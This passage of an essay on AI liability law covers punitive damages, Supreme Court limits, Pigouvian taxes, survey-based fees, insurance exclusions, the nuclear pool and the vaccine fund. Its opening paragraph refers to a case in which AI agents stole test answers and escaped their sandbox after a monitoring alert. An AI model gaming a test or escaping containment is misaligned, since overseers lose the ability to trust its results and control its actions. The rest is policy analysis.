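Weil told Filan that the formula looks fairly arbitrary. He sees no good reason to give every condition the same weight, and several of them are matters of degree. The Hugging Face breach illustrates his objection. Hanson gives no values for *M* and *F*, so suppose *M* is $1 million, *F* is 10 and Hugging Face lost $1 million. OpenAI's models were general-purpose, acted as agents and stole test answers, so they would meet three conditions and OpenAI would owe $2 billion. A jury might also find negligent monitoring, because of the June 27 alert, and a fight for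 control, because the agents had escaped from their sandbox. OpenAI would then owe $200 billion.

The formula also requires lawmakers to estimate the risk, which Hanson hoped to avoid. Setting *F* at 10 treats each extra condition as ten times more worrying. With *F* at 2, OpenAI would owe between $16 million and $64 million. To choose between the two values of *F*, lawmakers would have to ask how close each condition brings the world to a catastrophe.

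Still, his formula has the advantage of letting a developer estimate what it might owe. In a LessWrong post also called *foom liability*, the writer describes first seeing the proposal as a near-total ban on advanced AI, then coming to prefer it to a pause. The writer wants the most ambitious developers to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Weil agrees that a formula with numbers juries could easily estimate would be very useful, though he doubts anyone can write a good one yet. He thinks a legislature could enact one, but that judges are unlikely to impose one on juries.

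The victims need not receive all this money, because the developer's incentive depends only on what it pays. Hanson later added that much of the money should go to a more widely spread group. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil considers diverting part of it to an AI safety fund.

### Legal limits on punitive damages

US law would block most awards of this kind today. The rule that punitive damages require malice or recklessness is the easier obstacle to remove, since a state's legislature or courts could change it. Weil doesn't expect the courts to do so. Many lawyers think punitive damages should express society's disapproval, and punishing a company that was not reckless seems wrong to them. Filan remarked that Polinsky and Shavell had made their case decades ago without persuading the courts, and Weil agreed that this was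 discouraging.

Constitutional limits are harder to avoid. In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to uphold $2 million in punitive damages for a car buyer whose compensation was $4,000. The decision requires a court reviewing a punitive award to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, and to compare the award with the actual or potential harm to the claimant and with the civil penalties for similar conduct.

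The Court applied these guideposts in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). Curtis Campbell had caused a fatal car accident, and State Farm, his insurer, refused to settle the claims for his policy limit of $50,000. It assured him that his assets were safe, but after he lost at trial, its lawyer suggested that he put up "for sale" signs. The Utah courts awarded the Campbells $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court ruled that the punitive award was far too high. It declined to set a fixed limit but said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. When the compensation is substantial, the limit may be an amount equal to it.

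Weil's punitive award in the drug trial is 200 times the compensation. If punitive damages were limited to nine times the compensation, the developer would pay at most $90 million in them for creating a $2 billion risk. Under the same limit, an award of $810 billion would require an accident with $90 billion in compensatory damages, which is too large to call a near miss.

The Court also rejected the kind of reasoning that Polinsky and Shavell favor. Utah's highest court had defended the award partly by arguing that State Farm would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. The Supreme Court replied that this "had little to do with the actual harm sustained."

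*Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) creates a further problem because the Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the case. An Oregon jury had awarded a smoker's widow about $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages, after her lawyer asked it to think about all the other smokers in the state. The defendant has no chance to answer those people's claims, and the jury can only guess how many there are and how badly they were hurt. A jury may consider a risk to the public when judging how reprehensible the conduct was, but when it weighs potential harm, it may count only potential harm to the claimant.

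The victims of a catastrophe that never happened are even further removed from the case than other smokers. Justice Stevens's view, in dissent, would suit Weil better, because he thought punitive damages are a penalty for the public harm that a defendant has "caused or threatened".

The best precedent for Weil is *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), in which an oil company used a worthless deed to challenge another company's drilling rights. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 for the actual loss, a ratio of 526 to 1. Stuart explains in a law review article that the Court justified the award by the enormous losses the fraud could have caused if it had succeeded. Shernoff's *Punishing Patterns of Misconduct* quotes the Court's example of a near miss, in which a man fires a gun wildly into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses.

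A claimant's lawyer could argue that human extinction would have killed the claimant too. If a court counted the full $10 million value of that life, a punitive award of $20 million would be only twice the potential harm. If it multiplied the loss by a 1 in a million chance, the potential harm would be $10. A court would probably not ignore odds that low. TXO also acted in bad faith, as did the man with the gun in any ordinary sense, whereas a strictly liable developer may have been careful.

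A statute could help with some of this by dropping the recklessness requirement and warning developers in advance how much they might owe. Weil thinks such a warning would address much of the Court's concern about fair notice. A legislature could also set a large civil penalty for creating an uninsurable risk, so that a large award would look less extreme next to the penalty. In *State Farm*, the most relevant penalty was a $10,000 fine. But no state or federal statute can override the Constitution, and fair notice would not remove the objection that the jury would be punishing a developer for harm to strangers. A legislature would probably face less constitutional risk if it collected the money as a tax or fee, without asking a jury to punish anyone.

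### Charging before an accident

When a developer trains or releases a model, a government could charge the developer a tax equal to the model's expected harm to others, which economists call a Pigouvian tax. In Weil's illustration, the tax would be $81 billion. The developer would pay the same amount on average if it faced a 10% chance of a near miss that led to an $810 billion award, but the tax would require only a tenth as much money as the award. The developer would have to pay the tax even if a catastrophe came without warning.

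Weil supports carbon taxes but not a tax on AI risk. He told Filan that every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, so a government can tax each ton at the same rate. AI models of the same size can carry very different risks, so Weil wants to tax misalignment rather than AI in general. Suppose one developer's model creates $1 billion of expected harm, while a more careful competitor's model of the same size creates $100 million. A tax based on size would charge both developers equally and give neither a reason to be careful.

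He doubts that anyone can measure the difference before release. If a regulator could measure it, he says, the government might simply decide which models to allow, though a tax could still be useful because the benefits are uncertain too. His own plan for compulsory insurance still faces some of this difficulty, because a regulator would have to estimate in advance the worst harm each model could do.

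In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) tries to solve the measurement problem with a survey. Developers of models above a certain size would have to join a government program and pay a fee for each training run. In return, the government would cover losses too large for anyone to insure. A government agency would estimate the cost of each possible disaster, and experts would estimate its probability in a survey, perhaps once a year. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion and the survey put its chance at 1 in 10,000, the fee for that risk would be $1 billion.

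The experts would include the developers, who know the most but would like a low fee. Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an opinion and predicts what the others will say. Answers that are more common than the experts predicted earn a bonus. For example, if the experts expect 20% of the group to say that a disaster is likelier than 1 in 10,000, and 40% say so, that answer earns a bonus. People tend to treat their own view as evidence of what others think, so each expert's best guess at which answer will be surprisingly common is their own true opinion. This works only if the expert expects most of the others to be honest.

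For that reason, Trout wants most respondents to have no stake in the result, and would fine developers heavily for colluding. The program could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. A developer would then gain nothing by understating its own risk, but it could still raise its competitors' fees by exaggerating theirs. The method also rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so the survey would not correct honest experts who are all wrong about a disaster that has never happened.

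Trout criticizes the fees that American nuclear plants paid for government protection because the regulator based them on each plant's power output, so an operator could not lower its fee by running the plant more carefully. Trout's own fee could have the same flaw, since it would depend on the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. The sample survey question asks about "an AI trained on compute x", not about a particular company's precautions. Individualized fees, which Trout mentions, would fix this, but the experts would then have to know how careful each developer was. They may also be unable to get some of the evidence they need. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that no private evaluator could produce certain information about how much AI helps people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, which insurers would use to set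 prices.

The government's promise also helps justify Trout's fee, because developers would be paying for a rescue they might otherwise get for nothing. Governments often rescue important industries and help disaster victims whether or not they have promised to. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls the resulting carelessness "charity hazard" and expects it in the AI industry if a disaster is large enough to need an emergency response and the industry seems too important to fail. But no government could pay anyone after human extinction, so for that risk the fee is simply a tax. Trout accepts that the whole program is a Pigouvian tax "from another angle".

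Trout would spend the money on safety research by matching what developers contribute, with larger matches for projects that have more backers. Under the usual formula for this method, ten developers giving $1 million each would bring a project's total to $100 million, but a single developer giving $10 million would get no match. Matching addresses a problem that liability does not, which is that each developer would rather let the others pay for published safety research because all of them benefit from it.

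### Trout's objections to Weil

Trout has four objections to punitive damages for near misses. First, such damages would be unprecedented, might violate due process and would disrupt the rest of tort law. Second, accidents that are clearly related to an uninsurable risk might be hard to find. Third, courts would estimate the relationship inconsistently and without using all the available information. Fourth, the prospect of an award would be such an unclear signal to developers that they might spend money on lawyers instead of safety.

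The due process objection is strong after *Philip Morris*. Weil responds to the concern about inconsistent juries by arguing that individual mistakes do not matter much as long as juries are right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. That would be true if developers could pay any award, but when awards are near the limit of a developer's assets, random errors make the charge too low. Suppose a developer has $810 billion and the correct award is $810 billion, but half of juries award $400 billion and the other half $1,220 billion. The average award is correct, but the developer can never pay more than $810 billion, so it would pay an average of only $605 billion, about a quarter too little.

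Trout's method settles the figure in advance for everyone, although disagreement about the risk remains. A developer could see which risks raised its fee and plan accordingly. But if the survey were wrong, every developer would pay the wrong amount until the next survey.

### The evidence a charge would need

A court applying the test for an abnormally dangerous activity must decide whether a risk is high enough, but someone setting a charge must also say how high it is. A judge might find any of the three extinction risks in the table serious enough for strict liability, yet the largest award is nearly ninety times the smallest. If Abungu and his co-author are right that the evidence about AI cannot persuade lawmakers to impose strict liability, it will hardly persuade them to agree on a figure.

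Weil answers that every policy on AI risk, including safety regulations and subsidies, depends on such an estimate, even if nobody writes it down. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers regulation, but it would not help a claimant, who must persuade a jury to accept a particular figure and may get no punitive damages without one. A legislature could instead choose a deliberately low figure. In Weil's illustration, a developer charged as if extinction had a 1 in 10 million chance, when the true chance was 1 in a million, would pay for only a ninth of the risk, but that is still $9 billion more than it would otherwise pay.

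Legislators who doubt that AI is dangerous would probably find a tax or fee the hardest to accept, because developers would have to pay it even if nothing went wrong. Weil's argument that doubters should expect liability to cost little applies only to a charge that follows an accident, such as his own or Hanson's. With such a charge, a jury would have to estimate the size of the risk after the accident, the award would have to stay within the Supreme Court's limits, and the developer would have to be able to pay it.

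## Whether developers could pay and insurers would cover them

An AI developer that earns enough might easily afford a yearly charge for the risk of a catastrophe, even though nobody could pay for the catastrophe itself. Victims can collect compensation only if somebody holds enough capital when the accident happens.

Benjamin Todd's review of recent AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Suppose their models create a 0.1% chance each year of an accident costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, or 1% of revenue, and the companies could add that to their prices without losing many customers. If the chance were 1% and the loss $10 trillion, the expected loss would be $100 billion a year, equal to all of their revenue.

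| Chance each year | $10 billion loss | $100 billion loss | $1 trillion loss | $10 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |

Nine of the twelve charges come to 1% of revenue or less, so developers could often afford them. But even in the $1 billion case, someone must be liable for $1 trillion if the accident happens. A fund that collected $1 billion a year would take a thousand years to save that much, and the accident could happen in the first year.

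Insurers usually need far less capital than the total they promise to pay, because their customers' accidents rarely coincide. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with its own 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It can expect about 100 claims, costing $100 million, and will hardly ever get more than 130. Now suppose all 10,000 use the same AI model, and the only danger is a 1% chance a year that the model fails for everyone at once. The average cost is still $100 million a year. But in a year when the model fails, the insurer owes $10 billion, about 77 times the $130 million that would almost always cover the separate accidents.

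A charge that looks affordable can become very expensive if private investors have to supply the capital, because they also want to be paid for keeping money at risk. If they asked for 3% a year on top of ordinary interest to back a promise to pay up to $1 trillion, developers would pay $30 billion a year to cover an expected loss of $1 billion. Even at 0.5%, they would pay $5 billion.

### What the largest developers own

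Anthropic is the easiest developer to examine because it published its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It had $131 billion on hand before the sale, according to a commentator's close reading of the filing (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). The sale raised another $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), although some of that may have gone to existing shareholders. Anthropic could therefore have had up to about $212 billion, roughly forty times the assets of the developer in Ramakrishnan's example.

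Much of this money is already committed. Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion within twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, it had a net loss of $23.3 billion on revenue of $17 billion. It also returned to an operating loss, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Mowshowitz still considers the company profitable, because most of its loss in the first half of the year came from revaluing notes and it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. A charge of 1% of revenue would have added only $170 million to its third-quarter costs.

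If a disaster bankrupted Anthropic, most victims would be unsecured creditors. They would share what was left with other unsecured creditors, such as data-center owners whose contracts the company had broken. If each group were owed $200 billion and only $200 billion remained, victims would recover half their losses.

*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Victims could collect far less than that, because the valuation reflects expected future profits and would collapse after an accident that led governments or customers to stop using the company's models.

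The shareholders would still lose that value, which gives them a reason to prevent the accident. In Ramakrishnan's example, a strictly liable firm chose the best safety regime against a $200 billion accident once it had $37.5 billion at stake. Anthropic's shareholders have about forty times as much at stake. So the argument that strict liability gives weak incentives is much less persuasive for the richest developers than for the firm in the example, at least for accidents of that size. It still applies to a $10 trillion accident, because the shareholders' loss would be less than a sixth of the harm.

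BP survived liability of tens of billions of dollars. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven people and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP eventually put its own cost at about $65 billion. It paid by selling assets and using its earnings, with some installments spread over 18 years.

The California utility PG&E could not fully compensate its wildfire victims. State law made it pay for property that its power lines burned, even if it had been careful, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2019 after a series of deadly wildfires. It settled with the victims for $13.5 billion, half of it in its own shares, but the trust that distributed the settlement could pay only about 70% of each approved claim. A company can pay victims partly in its own shares, but only if its business still has value.

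### What insurers will cover

Weil's 2024 figure of about $10 billion is an upper limit for insurance policies of any kind. AI developers have found much less cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. Some specialist insurers sell policies for AI failures such as bad advice or leaked data. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, offered up to $50 million per policy when it launched in 2025. Cover of this size would pay for many lawsuits but not for a catastrophe.

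Anthropic told investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It added that individual insurers, and even the whole industry, might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It said insurers might also lack expertise (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026), which is a separate problem because more capital would not help an insurer tell a safe developer from a dangerous one.

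Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover one large loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Nobody was physically hurt in that dispute, and the settlement was less than a sixth of Weil's ceiling.

Insurers are also excluding AI risks from ordinary businesses' policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers preparing to exclude the risk. By November, such exclusions were spreading through general liability policies, which cover injuries and property damage, and through professional liability policies (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered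 for AI*).

A clause like that can apply broadly. Suppose a restaurant uses a chatbot to rewrite a recipe, the chatbot leaves out a warning about nuts, and a customer has a fatal allergic reaction. The restaurant would argue that the death arose out of its cooking, while the insurer would argue that it arose out of AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects many disputes over coverage. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) reports that John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and asked for something more nuanced.

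Not every insurer has taken this step. Most policies still did not mention AI in September, which leaves it unclear whether they cover it (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). Some British insurers have begun to cover AI explicitly, while American ones concentrate on excluding it (Law360, *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*). Erin Kenneally thinks insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). She may be right, but her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so she benefits if they believe they lack it.

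Most of these exclusions affect businesses that use AI rather than the companies that build it. But a business that loses its cover has a reason to ask the developer to pay for its losses instead. Sellers reports that Anthropic has promised some customers uncapped indemnities, meaning it will reimburse certain losses without limit. As insurers withdraw, more of the risk could shift to developers, who may not be able to insure it either.

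An insurer can refuse even a modest risk if it has no data to price it, so the exclusions do not prove that AI is extremely dangerous. They also do not prove that AI is uninsurable. Ordinary American home insurance has excluded nuclear accidents for decades, but victims of a reactor accident would have billions of dollars to claim from because Congress set up a separate scheme.

### The nuclear pool

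The Price-Anderson Act's limit of about $16.3 billion has two layers:

1. The operator buys $500 million of private insurance for each site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has put the average premium at about $1.3 million a year for a site with one reactor.
2. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the large American reactors contribute, whoever caused it. Each owes up to about $166 million per reactor, including a surcharge for legal costs. With 95 reactors, this adds about $15.8 billion.

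The owners pay nothing into the larger layer until an accident happens, but they must show the regulator that they could pay. After an accident, they would pay no more than about $25 million per reactor in any year, so paying the full sum would take nearly seven years. The companies owe nothing beyond $16.3 billion, and Congress would have to decide whether to compensate the remaining victims.

Japan instead makes nuclear plant owners strictly liable without limit. When three reactors at Tepco's Fukushima plant melted down in 2011, the law required the company to carry only ¥120 billion of cover, then about $1.5 billion. By 2023 the Japanese government estimated the total cost of compensation, cleanup and dismantling the plant at ¥23.4 trillion, roughly $160 billion. Tepco could not pay this alone, so the state advanced money for compensation, took control of the company, and is recovering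 the money over decades from Tepco and other nuclear companies. Cover up to the American limit would have paid about a tenth of the total cost.

The nuclear pool is attractive for AI mainly because its members do not have to set capital aside. Five frontier developers could match the $16.3 billion if each pledged about $3.3 billion. A $100 billion pool would require each to pledge $20 billion, which Anthropic could afford. A $1 trillion pool would require $200 billion from each, about as much cash as Anthropic could have had after its share sale, and most developers would probably fail before they finished paying.

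An AI pool would also need some features that the nuclear industry already has. No American reactor can run without a license, so the regulator can require reactor owners to join the pool. Congress would have to make joining an AI pool a condition of training or releasing frontier models. The pool would also need a way to decide whose model caused an accident, or a rule that it pays no matter whose model was responsible. And its members would have to stay in business after the accident. A power company still has customers after an accident at someone else's plant, although Japan did shut down all its reactors for a time after Fukushima. If one AI model caused a catastrophe, governments might immediately restrict similar models, and every member would lose revenue just as its payment came due.

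All the owners pay the same for one owner's accident, so the larger layer gives a careless owner little extra reason to take care. It does give the owners a reason to watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants.

### The tax on vaccines

The American fund for vaccine injuries covers many small losses instead of one enormous one. In the mid-1980s, after a wave of lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine, several manufacturers stopped selling it. In 1986, one of the remaining manufacturers raised its price to $11.40 a dose and set aside $8 of that for liability. Congress created the fund that year, and it began taking claims in 1988.

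Manufacturers pay a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents, so the tax on a shot against measles, mumps and rubella is $2.25. People who believe a vaccine injured them must claim from the fund before they can sue the manufacturer. They do not have to prove fault or a defect, and for listed injuries that appear within a set time, the law presumes that the vaccine was the cause. The fund pays medical costs without a fixed limit but no more than $250,000 for a death. By 2025 it had paid out more than $5 billion and held more than $4 billion.

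This arrangement could suit ordinary injuries from chatbots. If developers paid $1 a year for each of a billion AI users, the fund would receive $1 billion a year. That would compensate 4,000 families a year at $250,000 per death, or 100 at $10 million, the figure regulators use as the value of a life. The family of the dinner guest who died of mushroom poisoning could claim without proving that the chatbot was defective.

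Deciding what to tax would be harder for AI than for vaccines. Doses of a vaccine are much alike, but the same amount of computation can produce a poem or a working cyberattack. Someone would also have to list the injuries that AI is presumed to cause, and the evidence for that list would be harder to gather. Doctors can compare vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones, but almost everyone who could be compared with chatbot users has used a chatbot too, and a suicide usually has several causes.

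A flat tax per user would also share a weakness of Trout's fee, because a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one. The vaccine fund compensates people and keeps manufacturers in business, but other laws have to keep vaccines safe. The fund would also be far too small to cover a catastrophe. After nearly four decades, it holds less than 0.5% of $1 trillion.

### Compulsory insurance and who would escape it

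Legislators could require every frontier developer to carry a set amount of insurance. If no insurer would sell that much, the requirement would act as a ban, which Weil accepts for the riskiest models. To avoid a ban, legislators could copy the rule for commercial rocket launches. The Federal Aviation Administration calculates the largest loss each launch could plausibly cause to the public. The launch company must insure against that loss, up to $500 million or the most coverage it can buy at a reasonable price, whichever is less. The government promises to ask Congress for money to pay larger claims, up to a further limit.

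The launch rule sets a separate figure for each launch, so a safer design can reduce the insurance a company needs. The agency's engineers can calculate where a rocket's debris would fall, but nobody can yet do the equivalent for an AI model. If a regulator required the same amount of insurance from every developer, small developers would pay a much larger share of their revenue than large ones. At a premium of 2%, $1 billion of insurance costs $20 million a year. That is about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but twice the revenue of a startup that earns $10 million a year.

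Price-Anderson lets small reactors carry less insurance and stay out of the shared pool, and the government covers some of the difference. That makes sense because a small reactor contains less radioactive material. But a small AI company may have a model as dangerous as a large company's, especially if it started from weights that someone else published. Exempting small companies would then leave some of the worst risks uncovered and encourage large companies to set up small ones to qualify.

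Owners in other industries have used small companies to limit their liability. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi hit a pedestrian in New York. Carlton had divided his taxi business among ten corporations, each with two cabs and the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. The New York Court of Appeals refused to make him pay personally merely because the corporation that owned the taxi had so little money, and suggested that the legislature should raise the minimum if it was too low. A developer could put a risky model in a subsidiary with few assets. A statute could prevent this by making the parent company liable too, or by requiring insurance for each model, whichever company owns it.

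Open-weight models are harder to charge for. A large company that publishes weights to attract customers to its other products can pay a premium, but a university or a volunteer group has no revenue from the model. Suppose a university's model would bring the public $500 million of benefits and cause $50 million of expected harm. A strictly liable university probably wouldn't release the model, because it would receive none of the benefits and could have to pay for all the harm. A government that decided the benefits were worth the cost could pay the premium itself.

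It could also charge the cloud companies that run open-weight models for paying customers. This would cover most commercial use but miss criminals who download a model and run it on their own computers, which may be the most dangerous use.

Foreign developers create a similar gap. A US court can award damages against a company in China, but the victim may have no way to collect them. US law addresses this problem for oil spills by requiring operators of foreign tankers to prove they can pay before their ships enter a US port. The European product directive lets victims sue the importer if the manufacturer is outside the European Union. A cloud company that offers a foreign model could be held liable in the same way, but customs officers cannot stop someone from downloading the model directly.

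The larger the charge, the more serious this competition is. Few customers would switch to a foreign model over a 1% price increase, but many would if American developers had to double their prices, and the risk would then move to companies that American courts could not charge.

### When a charge should shrink the industry

Supporters of strict liability can answer some of these complaints with the reasoning of *Powell v. Fall*. They can argue that a developer, large or small, should not release a model if it cannot pay for the harm the model is expected to do.

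The reply works when a developer cannot afford the expected harm. It is weaker when the developer can afford that amount but nobody can put up the capital to cover the full loss. In the example of a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion loss, the expected harm is 1% of the two companies' revenue. If customers value the models at anything near what they pay, the models are probably worth having, but a rule that required someone to guarantee $1 trillion would still block them. Owners of large dams also could not pay for the worst flood their dams might cause, and few people think all those dams should be removed.

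A supporter could answer that one loss of $1 trillion is worse than a thousand separate losses of $1 billion, because a society can recover more easily from scattered losses. That would justify charging more than the expected loss, perhaps several times as much. At five times the expected loss, the two companies would pay 5% of their revenue, which would discourage some uses without ending the business.

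The reply also assumes that the activity will not move elsewhere. A charge would stop a careful university from publishing an open-weight model but would not affect a similar model that a foreign company had already released.

### The losses a charge can cover

A workable charge has to satisfy two conditions. If *p* is the yearly chance of a loss *L*, then *pL* must be a modest share of the developers' revenue, and somebody must be able to pay *L*. Suppose that "modest" means no more than 10% of the $100 billion. Then *pL* can be at most $10 billion, which allows a 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss or a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion loss. Revenue is growing quickly, so this limit will probably rise, but the capital is harder to find:

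| Size of loss | Who could pay it | What the charge would be |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about $300 million | Insurers, judging by reported cover | A premium |
| $300 million to $10 billion | A large developer, with some insurance | A premium plus the developer's own risk |
| $10 billion to about $100 billion | The richest developers over several years, or an industry pool | A pledge to pay after an accident |
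| $100 billion to a few trillion dollars | A government | A fee for government cover |
| $10 trillion or more | Nobody in full | In effect, a tax |

These boundaries are rough and apply to the richest developers. A startup could fail on a loss of $10 million. For losses up to about $100 billion, strict liability can achieve most of what its supporters want, because a developer would pay for the harm and insurers or other developers would have reasons to check its precautions.

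Above that amount, a charge works only if a government promises to pay victims and collects a fee for the promise. The US government could raise $1 trillion in an emergency, since Congress approved about $2 trillion of relief in one law in March 2020. A $10 trillion loss would be about a third of US annual output, and the accident might damage the economy that would have to pay for it.

For human extinction, only the size of the yearly charge matters. If each life is valued at $10 million, the two companies could pay the charge for a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction each year, but the charge for a 1 in a million chance would take most of their revenue. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Even the lower figure, spread evenly over twenty years, would mean a charge of $400 trillion a year, about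 4,000 times the two companies' revenue. A charge is of little use to someone who believes that estimate, and they should want the government to decide directly whether anyone may build the models.
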